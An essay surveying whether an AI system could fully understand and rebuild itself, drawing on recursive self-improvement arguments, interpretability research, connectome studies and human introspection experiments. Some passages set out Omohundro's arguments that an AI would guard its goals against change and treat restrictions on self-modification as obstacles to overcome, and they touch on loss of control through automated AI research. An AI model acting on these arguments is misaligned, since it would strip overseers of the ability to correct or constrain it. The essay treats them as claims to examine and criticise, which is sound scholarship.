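# Whether a machine mind can fully understand and redesign itself

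## The question and its terms

Recursive self-improvement is a hypothetical process in which an AI system designs a better AI system, which designs a better one still, with each round increasing the ability to carry out the next. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This remained speculation for decades. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that it has since become plausible, because AI systems can now write programs, do research and work coherently over long periods, and companies have begun to pursue it deliberately.

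Good's argument leaves open how the machine would do this. It might build a successor (the changed or newly built system that takes over from the one that made it) by trial and general engineering knowledge, much as human engineers do. Or it might read its own workings, understand them and use that understanding to rebuild itself. It is disputed whether a machine mind could do the second. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro put forward an influential version of the view that a machine mind can inspect everything it consists of, so a capable enough one could understand all of itself and rebuild itself better. The opposing view is that any mind runs on a physical mechanism it did not design and mostly cannot see, so it can neither make itself fully rational nor redesign itself at will.

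A mind's substrate is the physical mechanism it runs on, such as neurons or chips. Arguments of the second kind are often called arguments from embodiment, a word that covers at least three kinds of dependence: on the substrate, on exchange with an environment, and on a felt, practical grasp of that environment. A computer program depends on its substrate, but whether it has the other two kinds of dependence is a separate question. An argument based on one kind does not automatically apply to the others.

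### What is inside a neural network

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, which engineers call neurons because of a loose resemblance to the cells in a brain. Each unit takes the numbers x₁, x₂ and so on that arrive from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes a simple function f of the total to the next layer:

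output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The weights w and the offset b, which engineers usually count as a weight too, determine what the network does. A language model is a network of this kind with billions of weights or more. It takes in a text and calculates which piece of text is likely to come next.

Training sets the weights. For example, a network with a single unit and one weight, without f or b, can be trained to triple its input. The weight starts at 1, so for an input of 2 the network gives 2 instead of 6. The training algorithm squares the error to get 16 and calculates how steeply the squared error would change if the weight rose a little. The slope is −16, which means that a slightly larger weight would reduce the error. The algorithm then moves the weight against the slope, and with a step size of 0.1 the weight goes from 1 to 2.6. The output becomes 5.2 and, after another round,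 5.84. Further rounds bring the weight arbitrarily close to 3, though nobody entered that value into the network.

Training a large model repeats this over a huge amount of material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes a first stage in which a model works through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and later stages that refine the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers in mathematics.

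Nobody writes the weights by hand because nobody knows what to write. In an ordinary program for addition, a programmer writes the rule for carrying a digit and can point to the line that contains it. A language model may also carry digits, but the mechanism arose in training and may involve a great many weights, none of them labelled. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies of the company's own models "arrive inscrutable to us", and that the developers do not understand how the models do most of what they do. Researchers have since made some of these strategies visible, but the 2026 safety report still described the inner workings of models as poorly understood. A machine could open the file containing its own weights and read the numbers easily, but it is hard to work out the design from them, so this access settles little about whether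 the machine could fully understand and redesign itself.

### Understanding oneself

Self-understanding, as far as it bears on redesign, is the ability to predict, explain and deliberately redesign one's own workings. A person can have any one of these three abilities without the others. A violinist whose bow hand trembles on stage may know from long experience that it will tremble in the opening minutes of a concert, but not know why or how to stop it. A colleague who once studied medicine can explain his own tremor in terms of adrenaline and muscle, but he cannot predict which concerts will bring it on or use the explanation to steady his hand. Another player tries one exercise after another until her tremor goes for good, but she could not have predicted which exercise would work and cannot explain why it did.

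Conitzer imagines an alien with a poor intuition for mechanics who might predict the outcome of any Newtonian experiment and still never think of the wheel. So if a machine accurately forecasts its own answers, that shows it can predict itself, but other evidence is needed to show that it can explain or rebuild itself.

A mind is transparent to the extent that it can inspect and correctly describe its own workings, and opaque to the extent that it cannot. One way to produce such a description is introspection, in which an internal state causes the mind's report about that state. A violinist who uses his medical training to explain his own tremor is not introspecting, since he could explain anyone's tremor the same way. The distinction matters for machines that have read a great deal about machines, because they could describe themselves from that reading without introspecting.

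The philosopher Thomas Metzinger uses "transparent" in nearly the opposite sense. Metzinger (2005), in *Précis*, a summary of his theory of consciousness, calls transparency "a special form of darkness". Someone who looks at a book experiences the book but has no access to the brain processes that produce the experience. Metzinger thinks the same is true of the experience of being a self, because the brain builds a model of the whole organism and cannot recognise it as a model. A mind whose picture of itself is transparent in Metzinger's sense is, to that extent, opaque in the sense defined above. The definition of transparency above is closer to what Metzinger (2018), in *Dretske on transparency*, calls "epistemic transparency", the thesis that a mind cannot be systematically wrong about itself. That thesis is stronger than the definition requires, since a mind may describe itself correctly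 and still be capable of error. Metzinger considers the thesis long refuted for human beings. Patients with Anton–Babinski syndrome, for example, have lost their sight through damage to the visual cortex but consistently deny that they are blind.

### Changing oneself

Self-modification is a lasting change in how a system works, produced by the system's own operation. In 2026 Florentin Koch proposed distinctions that make this definition usable for both people and machines.

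The first term to define is the system boundary, which determines what counts as "itself". For a language model, the boundary can enclose the model alone, the model and its training process, or the whole laboratory, including its engineers and computers. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. This difficulty is practical. Conitzer took part in a working group that was to list conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement, and its members soon found they had to define the term. Does the process count if people still carry out some of the steps, or if they only supply hardware or only approve what the AI system proposes?

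In extreme cases, the boundary decides the answer almost by itself. A language model in ordinary use does not alter its weights, so the model alone does not modify itself in that respect. A laboratory, however, modifies itself every day, and Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee, points out that using AI to improve AI is an old practice in the field. The hard cases lie between these two, and Koch's rule for them is that the boundary must not shift from one example to the next without notice.

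Internal access is what a system can represent about its own workings, while external access is what an outside engineer or instrument can read or change in it. An engineer can copy every weight of a language model without giving the model any knowledge of them, just as a doctor can view a brain scan without the patient learning anything from it. The clearest case would be a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Its operators could stop it and read the state of any simulated neuron, but the emulated person would know no more about those neurons than the original person did unless someone shared the readings. Koch suggests that human and artificial minds may be opaque in different places.

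Representing something also differs from controlling it. In Koch's example, a person receives a complete map of the connections in her own brain but still cannot alter a chosen one. Conversely, a program with permission to start a training run on its own weights has a powerful means of changing itself, even if it represents nothing of what the run will change. Koch calls a modification reflexive when the system represents what is to be modified and that representation helps bring the modification about. Otherwise the modification is blind. A fluent self-description does not make a change reflexive if the change would have gone the same way without it.

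Changes also differ in depth. At the shallowest level, the system acts without changing its organisation. At the next level, it changes a local rule, meaning how it responds to a particular kind of input. A deeper change alters the mechanism that changes rules, or a rule that governs other rules. The deepest change alters the evaluation criterion, the standard for judging whether a change is an improvement. Depth is independent of reflexivity, since a system can alter its whole way of learning blindly or alter a single habit in full knowledge of what it is doing.

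### One example: a model that is bad at sums

Suppose a language model makes mistakes when it adds long numbers, and we measure success by the share of correct final answers on a fixed test. There are at least four ways to improve the model.

| Change | What differs afterwards | Depth | Boundary needed for self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new prompt: "add column by column and write down every carry" | The text the model is working on | None | Does not arise for the model alone |
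| New weights, from further training on worked sums | How the model responds to sums | A local rule | The model with its training process |
| A new training method, which picks practice sums from those the model last got wrong | How later training alters the weights | The mechanism that changes rules | The model with its training process and whatever chooses the method |
| A new standard, under which an answer counts only if every written step is right | Which later changes count as improvements | The evaluation criterion | A boundary that includes whoever sets the standard, today usually the laboratory |

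When a user types an instruction into the prompt, its effect ends with the conversation. But many AI systems can store notes and load them at the start of the next task. If the notes count as part of the system, a model that writes itself the instruction about carries has made a lasting change to a local rule without changing any weights.

New weights and a new training method can produce the same test score, so the score alone is not enough to determine which changed. Koch proposes a transfer test, in which the model next learns something else, such as fractions. If only the weights for addition have changed, the model should learn fractions much as it would have before. If the training method has changed, the course of learning should be different across several subjects.

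A model that can order its own training illustrates the questions of access and control. Suppose it gets a poor score and starts a standard run on a thousand sums. Its weights change and its addition improves, but the modification is blind because it did not depend on anything the model represented about how it adds. If the model instead correctly represents that it loses the carry after the fourth digit, and orders practice on such sums for that reason, the modification is reflexive, although it is no deeper than the blind one. To find out which has happened, an experimenter could alter the representation, say from the fourth digit to the seventh, and see whether the model then orders different sums. Finding information about carries in the network's activity shows that a researcher can read it there, but leaves open whether the model uses it.

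Unlike the other changes, the new standard raises the question of how to judge whether counting every written step is better than counting final answers. By the old standard, the new one is better only so far as checking the steps leads to more right answers, so in that sense the old standard still governs. If the judgment rests on some further standard, the same question arises about that one. Koch concludes that a system can revise any of its criteria at some time, but that each revision relies on some standard that stays fixed during it. In practice, designers generally set the rewards and tests by which language models improve, and Koch knows of no uncontroversial case in which an artificial system has revised its own evaluation criterion.

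### Why forecasts of catastrophe depend on the answer

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as advanced AI systems coming to operate outside human control, with no clear path to regaining it. Forecasts that this could happen suddenly depend on AI improving faster than people can respond. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how it might, with AI systems building better successors while people lose the opportunities and expertise to find and fix faults. The paper also identifies possible limits on the speed of improvement, including the computing power that experiments consume and training runs that can take three months or more. A mind that could read and directly rewrite its own workings might escape some of these limits, whereas one that did not understand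 itself would have to test its changes, which takes time and gives people something to observe. The forecasts do not depend entirely on self-understanding, because AI systems already write most of the code at leading AI companies and can speed up research without understanding themselves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats recursive improvement as something that could increase the risk of an existential catastrophe but is neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

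## The case that a machine mind could see all of itself

The first writers to expect self-improving machines disagreed about how much self-knowledge the machines would need. Some assumed only that a machine could design better machines. Others described a machine working on its own mind, and a few thought it would have to understand that mind in detail before changing it.

### What the optimists claimed

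Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected the first such machine to contain a vast artificial neural network that learned from reward and punishment, much as a child does. He thought his theory of how groups of brain cells store meanings would make the machine's behaviour "partly explicable". Its builders would not need to know in detail how it represented meanings, because those representations would largely form through the network's own operation if its parameters were well chosen. The builders would find good parameters by successive approximation. They would therefore only partly understand the machine, and Good's argument, which rests on the machine's skill as a designer, gives no reason why it would understand itself better. Good did suggest that a machine could "gradually improve itself out of all recognition", but he meant by acquiring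 new equipment.

In *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from his book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec places the idea in a longer progression from evolution to learning to culture that ends with our descendants designing "their yet smarter progeny". The robots in the article learn through signals of success and trouble. A program catalogues the conditions that usually came before each signal, and the robot then seeks or avoids those conditions. This changes the robot's behaviour without giving it an explanation of why the change works.

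*Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992) comes closer to describing a mind that rebuilds itself. Moravec imagines human minds that have moved into computers and must support themselves among artificial intelligences. They need a simulated body, because people deprived of all sensation soon begin to hallucinate, but the simulation makes them slow and expensive to run. To keep up, they gradually replace their innermost mental processes with programs bought from the AIs. Moravec praises the resulting bodiless mind for its "clarity of thought", though he no longer considers it human. These minds can, however, replace a process without understanding how it worked, as long as they know what it did for the rest of the mind.

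In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, described a "seed AI" designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, reports one of Yudkowsky's proposals for it, a "codic cortex" that would perceive program code as the visual cortex perceives objects. People see a blue object as blue under both yellow and red light. Similarly, a mind with a codic cortex would see, without having to work it out as a human programmer does, that two programs for the Fibonacci sequence are the same program in different forms, even if one calls itself and the other uses a loop.

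Sotala surveys the advantages that any digital mind might have over a human one. He says that to modify itself, such a mind must understand its architecture well enough to know which changes are sensible. He thinks engineers could meet this condition by building an AI to be easy to understand, and that the AI might even read its own design documents. He expects more difficulty for uploads, which are human minds that have moved into computers.

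The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more modest claim in *Superintelligence* (2014). He lists "editability" among the advantages of digital minds because it is easier to try out variations in software than in living tissue. Experimenters could, for example, add neurons to one region of an emulated brain, or make the existing ones more excitable, and watch what happened. They would not need to know beforehand what the region does.

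The argument in Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) hardly requires a machine to understand itself. It relies on what he calls an extendible method for producing intelligent systems, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. If engineers create a human-level AI by machine learning, they can probably improve the learning algorithm soon afterwards and get an AI above the human level. That AI would be better at designing AI.

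Most of these arguments claim only that a digital mind would have better access to itself than a human has, or would be better at design. Yudkowsky and Sotala treat self-understanding as something engineers would have to build in. Omohundro goes furthest, arguing that almost any sufficiently powerful system would try to understand itself in detail, whether or not its makers planned for it.

### The argument in four premises

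The strong version, in which a machine reads its own mind and rebuilds it, has to be assembled from several of these texts. It needs four premises:

1. A digital mind can read and copy its own state exactly.
2. Whatever it can read, it can come to understand.
3. Whatever it understands, it can improve.
4. A mind with these abilities would use them to make itself coherent, so that all its choices served one consistent set of goals.

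The premise about reading and copying is the most secure. A program is stored entirely as numbers, which a computer can copy without error. Storage is no obstacle either. Moravec estimated in *Pigs in Cyberspace* that fewer than 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 terabytes, would encode the equivalent of a human brain. That much data fits on a handful of today's hard drives.

The copy must include everything that affects behaviour. For a language model, this means the weights, the text it is working on, any notes it has stored and the random numbers that help select its words. Even the order of the arithmetic can matter. Computers round their results, so in the usual format (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3), and a machine that spreads its sums over many processors may add in a different order on each run. Engineers can fix the order, but this slows the computation somewhat.

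A machine mind that could inspect itself may not have permission to. A language model in ordinary use cannot open the file that holds its weights, although a model with internet access could download them if its developer has published them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) argues that such restrictions would not hold for long, since an intelligent system with a reason to change itself would treat them as problems to solve.

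### From reading to understanding

The second premise rests on a common view that the mind is a program running on the hardware of the brain, and that cognitive science could in principle discover the algorithm. Schneider (2008), in *Future Minds*, attributes this view to transhumanists, who hope to transform human beings through technology. Even if the view is correct, it leaves open how much work the discovery would take and whether the result would be simple enough to use.

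The neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether being able to read a machine's internal state is enough to understand it, using a machine that people already understood. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they applied the standard methods of their field to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early home computers. Hobbyists had photographed the chip and reconstructed its circuits, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 transistors while it ran three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They had more complete data than any neuroscientist has had about a brain, because they knew every connection, could record every transistor at every moment, and could repeat any experiment on a fresh copy.

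They first disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the other 385 stopped some games but not others. The chip has no circuits for particular games. Each of these 385 transistors does some small general job, such as part of an addition, which one game needs at the start and another does not. A researcher who found the same pattern in a brain might wrongly conclude that certain cells specialise in *Donkey Kong*.

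Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the screen, averaged the activity of whole regions, and tested whether activity in one region predicted activity in another. Using a statistical method that reduces many signals to a few, they found the clock that keeps the chip in step and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But even together, the analyses did not reveal how the chip is organised to fetch an instruction, decode it, move numbers between small stores called registers and send them to a unit that does arithmetic.

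The chip can be understood, since engineers designed it and students learn how it works. They begin with the concepts of a register and an instruction, so they know what to look for. Jonas and Kording point out that a processor differs from a brain in many ways, so methods that fail on a processor may do better on a brain. Still, complete access and unlimited experiments did not produce understanding on their own, even for a device with a few thousand parts. A mind that read its own state would also need the right concepts to describe what it read.

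Biologists have been in a similar position with the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* since 1986, when John White and colleagues published a nearly complete wiring diagram of its 302 neurons. The diagram has helped researchers trace the circuits for particular behaviours, such as backing away from a touch. But it does not show how strongly each connection acts or, in some cases, whether it excites or inhibits. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The responses often differed from what researchers would predict from the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells with no direct connection to them.

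In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024), Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues mapped about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million connections in the brain of a fruit fly. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simple simulation from this map that correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and which ones the fly needs to start feeding. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled the fly's motion-detecting circuits using older reconstructions of parts of its visual system. The reconstructions showed the connections but not their strengths, which the team found by training the model to detect motion. The simulated cells then behaved much as real ones had in earlier experiments. In 2025 a team at the Janelia Research Campus in the United States released a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system. Researchers have used these maps to explain particular circuits and suggest experiments,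 but nobody can yet derive the fly's full range of behaviour from them, let alone work out how to build a cleverer fly.

The animal studies are limited as evidence about machines because a wiring diagram leaves out much of what determines an animal's behaviour, whereas a neural network's file leaves out nothing. The motion-detection model is still instructive, because the researchers learned much more from the wiring once they added an assumption about what the circuit was for.

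### Copying a brain without understanding it

The plan for whole brain emulation is deliberately designed to copy a brain without requiring anyone to understand how it thinks. *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, proposes scanning a brain in fine detail, recording its components and connections, and simulating how each component affects its neighbours. The engineers would need to know how neurons and synapses work, but not how a brain recognises a face or makes a plan, since those abilities should follow if the simulation gets the small parts right. Nobody knows how small the parts have to be, so Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of the computing power needed range from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ calculations per second, as Sotala reports.

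The economist Robin Hanson applied this to self-improvement in *The Age of Em* (2016), a study of a future economy of emulated people. He compares emulation to moving an old program to a new type of computer. A company can write software that imitates the old computer and run the program on it without reading the program's code, but the program remains as hard to change as before. Evolution had no need to make the brain understandable to engineers, and the brain's parts depend on one another in many ways. Hanson therefore expects emulated people to find some useful adjustments, such as running faster or mimicking the effects of drugs, but to leave most of the mind's design unchanged for a long time.

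Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He does not regard brain emulation as a clearly extendible method, because beyond a certain point, better emulation makes the copy more accurate but not more intelligent. He adds that emulations might still help by running on faster hardware or by teaching researchers how brains work. An emulated person would fully satisfy the premise about reading and copying, but the premise about understanding would be no closer to being met until somebody did the research into how brains work.

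### How much of a language model outsiders can explain

A language model lies somewhere between the microprocessor and the brain. Researchers can read and alter every number in it, as they can with the chip, but nobody designed its internal organisation. Interpretability research tries to work out that organisation, and its results indicate how much understanding external access has produced so far.

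In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied one of the company's models. Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers first trained a substitute for parts of the network, whose units are rarely active and tend to represent one recognisable thing each. For a given prompt, they then traced which of these units influenced which others in producing the answer. Finally, they suppressed or strengthened some of the units in the original model and checked whether the answer changed as they expected from the trace.

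The method has explained some of what a model does. When the model adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. This differs from how children learn to add at school, and the researchers had not programmed it. But they reported getting satisfying insight from the method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The substitute network also fails to reproduce part of the original's activity, so that part stays unexplained. According to Anthropic, tracing a prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours.

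At the end of 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. It had turned to narrower questions whose answers it could check, such as why a model behaved oddly in a particular test. The 2026 safety report's description of models as poorly understood fits this record. By then researchers could explain selected behaviours on selected prompts and could often find where a model stores particular information, but they had no general account of any leading model that an engineer could have used to redesign it.

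### Four replies

Defenders of the premise about understanding can answer that all this evidence concerns human researchers, who are slow, few and limited in what they can hold in mind, and that a machine could build better tools. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used the language model GPT-4 to write a short description of what activates each of the 307,200 neurons in a much smaller model, GPT-2 XL. They scored each description by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activity, with 1 as a perfect score. Only a little over 1,000 descriptions reached 0.8. Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4, so this result is weak evidence about what they could do. But the experiment used a large model to study a small one, whereas a mind that studies itself has more to study whenever it grows.

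A machine might also have plenty of time to study itself. It could pause a copy of itself and examine the copy for as long as it liked, or run many investigations in parallel. This would help if the network contains an organisation that nobody has had the patience to find, but less so if much of the network's skill consists of millions of small adjustments with no simpler description. A complete account of those adjustments would be about as long as the network itself. Researchers do not know how much of a network's skill is of each kind.

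Sotala suggests that a digital mind could also make thousands or millions of copies of itself, change something in each and see what happens. Such experiments can reveal what a part does without any prior theory. But Jonas and Kording could do the same with their microprocessor. They tested each transistor individually, and testing every pair would have taken more than six million further experiments. A network with a billion weights has about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, so an experimenter cannot try them all and needs some idea of which to try. Copies are more obviously useful for finding out whether a change works than for finding out why it works.

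The most promising reply is that engineers could design a mind to be legible from the start, as Yudkowsky and Sotala proposed. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI took a small step in this direction in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small language models with nearly all weights forced to zero, so that each unit had few connections. They then looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do a simple task, such as closing a quotation in a computer program with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. These parts were on average about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers could follow some of them from beginning to end. However, the sparse models needed far more computing power than ordinary ones to reach the same ability.

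Whether a future machine mind could read and understand its own workings may depend on how its makers choose to design it. Competition currently favours the designs that perform best for their cost, and those are opaque. An opaque system might be clever enough to build a legible successor from scratch. That successor would understand itself, though the system that built it never had.

### From understanding to improvement

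The history of software gives the third premise some support. Sotala cites a US presidential advisory council's report that computers became about 43 million times faster at a standard production planning problem between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000. People who understood the old algorithms found better ones, and a digital mind might do the same for its own. In the simplest case, it would read a paper about a better version of an algorithm it uses and switch to that version.

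Sotala also describes how such gains could build on each other. An AI that gets better at recognising patterns can notice inefficiencies in itself, and removing them frees computing time for finding more. This continues only as long as the AI can find further improvements with reasonable effort. A good explanation of a mechanism can also show that it is already close to the best possible, or that improving it in one respect would make it worse in another.

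Chalmers identifies the assumption at issue as a "proportionality thesis", according to which increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He allows that it could fail. Suppose a system becomes 10% more intelligent and uses the gain to make a successor that is 5% more intelligent again, which makes one that is a further 2.5% more intelligent, and so on. The improvement never stops, but the total approaches a limit about 21% above the starting point:

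1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

A machine mind that understood itself perfectly could see every possible improvement to itself, but that understanding would not make the improvements any larger.

### Why a mind might make itself coherent

The fourth premise comes from *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), which defines a drive as a tendency that an advanced AI system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it. Omohundro's argument covers any system that pursues a goal by choosing the actions most likely to achieve it, whether the goal is grand or trivial and whether the system is a neural network or another type of program.

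Such a system can change its own software and hardware. These changes matter more than its other actions because they affect everything it does afterwards. The system could permanently improve how efficiently it searches, but it could also accidentally alter its goal and work for the wrong one from then on. Omohundro infers that it would have equally strong incentives to improve itself and to be careful, so it would try to build a detailed model of its own workings before changing them.

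Omohundro next argues that an opaque system would want to make its goals explicit. At first the goals may be only implicit in a complicated algorithm. A chess program, for example, may tend to win without containing any statement that winning is good. This does no harm as long as the program stays the same. But a system that can look ahead will realise that its later versions will modify themselves too, and rewriting a complicated algorithm without knowing which parts carry the goal may destroy the goal by accident. If the system wants later changes to serve its present goal, Omohundro argues, it should state that goal clearly.

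Most systems will have several goals that sometimes conflict, so the statement has to say how much each one counts. Economists do this with a utility function, which assigns a number u to every outcome according to how desirable it is. An agent then compares actions by their expected utility, in which p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the outcomes if it takes the action:

expected utility = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …

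Suppose a robot values a win at chess at 10, a win at checkers at 6 and a loss at either at 0. If it has a 50% chance of winning at chess and a 90% chance at checkers, the expected utilities are 5 and 5.4, so it should play checkers.

Omohundro then appeals to a theorem that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. He says that an agent whose choices do not fit any utility function can be exploited, meaning that it can lose resources and gain nothing by its own standards. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Starting in Chicago, she pays to go to New York, then to Memphis, and then back to Chicago. If each trip costs 100 dollars, she ends up where she began with 300 dollars less, and she has reason to set off again.

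People and animals have such inconsistencies too, but competition mainly pushes them to lose the ones that competitors currently exploit. Omohundro thinks a self-improving AI could go further, because it would have an incentive to look for every weakness in its own structure that anyone might ever exploit, and to remove them all if this did not take too many resources. At the limit it would behave as the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. It would also protect its utility function against change, because a system whose goals change will generally achieve less of its current goals. Omohundro mentions three exceptions: a system whose goal concerns the contents of its own utility function, one that needs the storage space the function takes up, and one that deters enemies by adopting a desire for revenge, even if acting on it would use up its own resources.

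*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, describes arguments of this sort as intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and models some of them mathematically. Others doubt the arguments' starting point. In *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the opening contributor asks why a program that merely happens to make intelligent decisions would try to stabilise its goals. Another replies that Omohundro has assumed a system with certain properties and then shown that it has them. Bees store honey for the winter without knowing that they do, and chess programs that beat every human being do nothing to clarify their goals. Defenders in the same discussion answer that Omohundro is talking about general intelligence, and that a chess program cannot represent anything beyond the board. That answer saves the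 argument for systems that plan broadly and over long periods, but leaves open whether every powerful AI must be such a system.

Another contributor points out that a successor can have the right goals without anyone having written them down, just as a person can construct a number that has factors without working out what they are. To keep its goals, an opaque system could copy the relevant parts unchanged and improve only its memory or speed. Copying would be risky if the system did not know which parts were relevant, but with a network it did not understand, copying might be less risky than trying to translate the whole network into an explicit formula.

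Omohundro shows why an opaque system of the right type would have a reason to understand itself. To do so, the system would have to get from reading its own workings to understanding them, and the incentive does not make that step easier. The theorem does not help either. It establishes that a utility function describes a consistent agent's choices, but the function need not be written anywhere inside the agent, and the agent may be unable to say what the function is.

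Perfect self-knowledge would not always be enough either. The traveller with circular preferences could become consistent by reversing any one of the three. If she reverses her preference for Chicago over Memphis, Memphis becomes her favourite city. Reversing Memphis over New York makes it New York, and reversing New York over Chicago makes it Chicago. The three preferences do not determine which one she should reverse. If nothing else in her mind settles the matter, she could understand herself completely and still have to choose what to want.

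## What having a body could do to a mind's self-knowledge

The sceptical argument from embodiment accepts that a mind may have good reasons to understand itself, but denies that it could get very far. The argument has three premises: thought depends on a body, or at least on some physical mechanism; the thinker did not design that mechanism and cannot see most of it; and a mind can correct or redesign only what it can see. The third premise is easy to leave unstated. If all three are true, reflection will leave most of what drives a mind unchanged, so the mind can neither make itself fully rational nor rebuild itself at will.

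Few researchers dispute that thought needs a physical mechanism. The evidence that the thinker cannot see this mechanism comes from philosophers' descriptions of what it is like to have a body and psychologists' tests of how well people explain their own choices. Almost all of this evidence is about humans, so it may not apply to software.

### How the body stays out of sight

The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty argued in *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945) that a person's own body is not just another object they perceive. We can't walk around our own body the way we can walk around a table to see its far side. To observe it that way, we would need a second body, which we couldn't observe that way either. He thought that when we act, we rely on a body schema, a standing sense of where our limbs are and what they can do.

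In *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction*, the philosopher Wolfendale (2021) treats phantom limbs as key evidence for such a schema, because people who have lost an arm may still feel it. He also mentions the rubber hand illusion, in which an experimenter hides a person's hand and strokes it in the same way as a visible rubber hand, and the person comes to feel that the rubber hand is their own. The person feels what the schema produces, but not how their brain combines sight and touch to produce it.

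In *The Absent Body* (1990), Drew Leder, a philosopher trained in medicine, described several ways the body escapes notice. We perceive through our sense organs and so tend not to perceive the organs themselves; the eye, for example, does not see itself. Our internal organs escape notice because we have little sensation of them and almost no control over them. According to Leder, we mainly notice the body when something goes wrong, as in pain or illness. Even then we may learn little about the cause, since a patient cannot tell from a stomach ache whether she has an ulcer.

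Wolfendale gives similar examples to show that "immediacy does not imply transparency". He has no experience of his spleen as a distinct thing that affects what he does. When he reaches for a coffee cup, he makes one fluid movement. On reflection he can pick out what his shoulder, elbow and wrist are doing, then his fingers, then their joints, but he is not aware of anything beyond that.

In *Being No One* (2003), Metzinger argues that the brain cannot recognise its model of the organism as a model, and that this shapes the mind's picture of itself. Introspection reaches the finished content of the model but not the earlier stages of processing that produced it. Because nothing in the content shows that the brain made it, the person takes it for reality. Metzinger suggests two reasons why evolution did not remove this limit. An animal that has to flee from a predator gains nothing from also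 representing that its view of the predator is a construction. And a brain that modelled itself, then modelled itself doing the modelling, and so on, would never finish.

These reasons explain why evolved minds would be like this, but they don't prove that every mind must be. Metzinger allows that a system could recognise its model of itself as a model throughout, though he thinks it would then lack the experience of being a self. Descriptions of experience are also limited as evidence, because they show what people fail to notice when they attend to themselves but not how often their beliefs about themselves are wrong.

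### What people miss about their own choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a test of those beliefs in which 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair furthest to the right almost four times as often as the one furthest to the left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

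In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered seemingly unrelated questions. Some of the pairs were chosen to steer the answers. For example, students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, such pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

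Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked to explain their behaviour often do not look back at the process that produced it. They apply a general theory about what usually causes such behaviour, and they are right when the theory happens to fit. This account is supported by an older experiment in which Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. One solution was to attach a weight to a cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third credited his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had shown to be useless. All of them said that the twirling had helped them and that the swinging cord had played no part.

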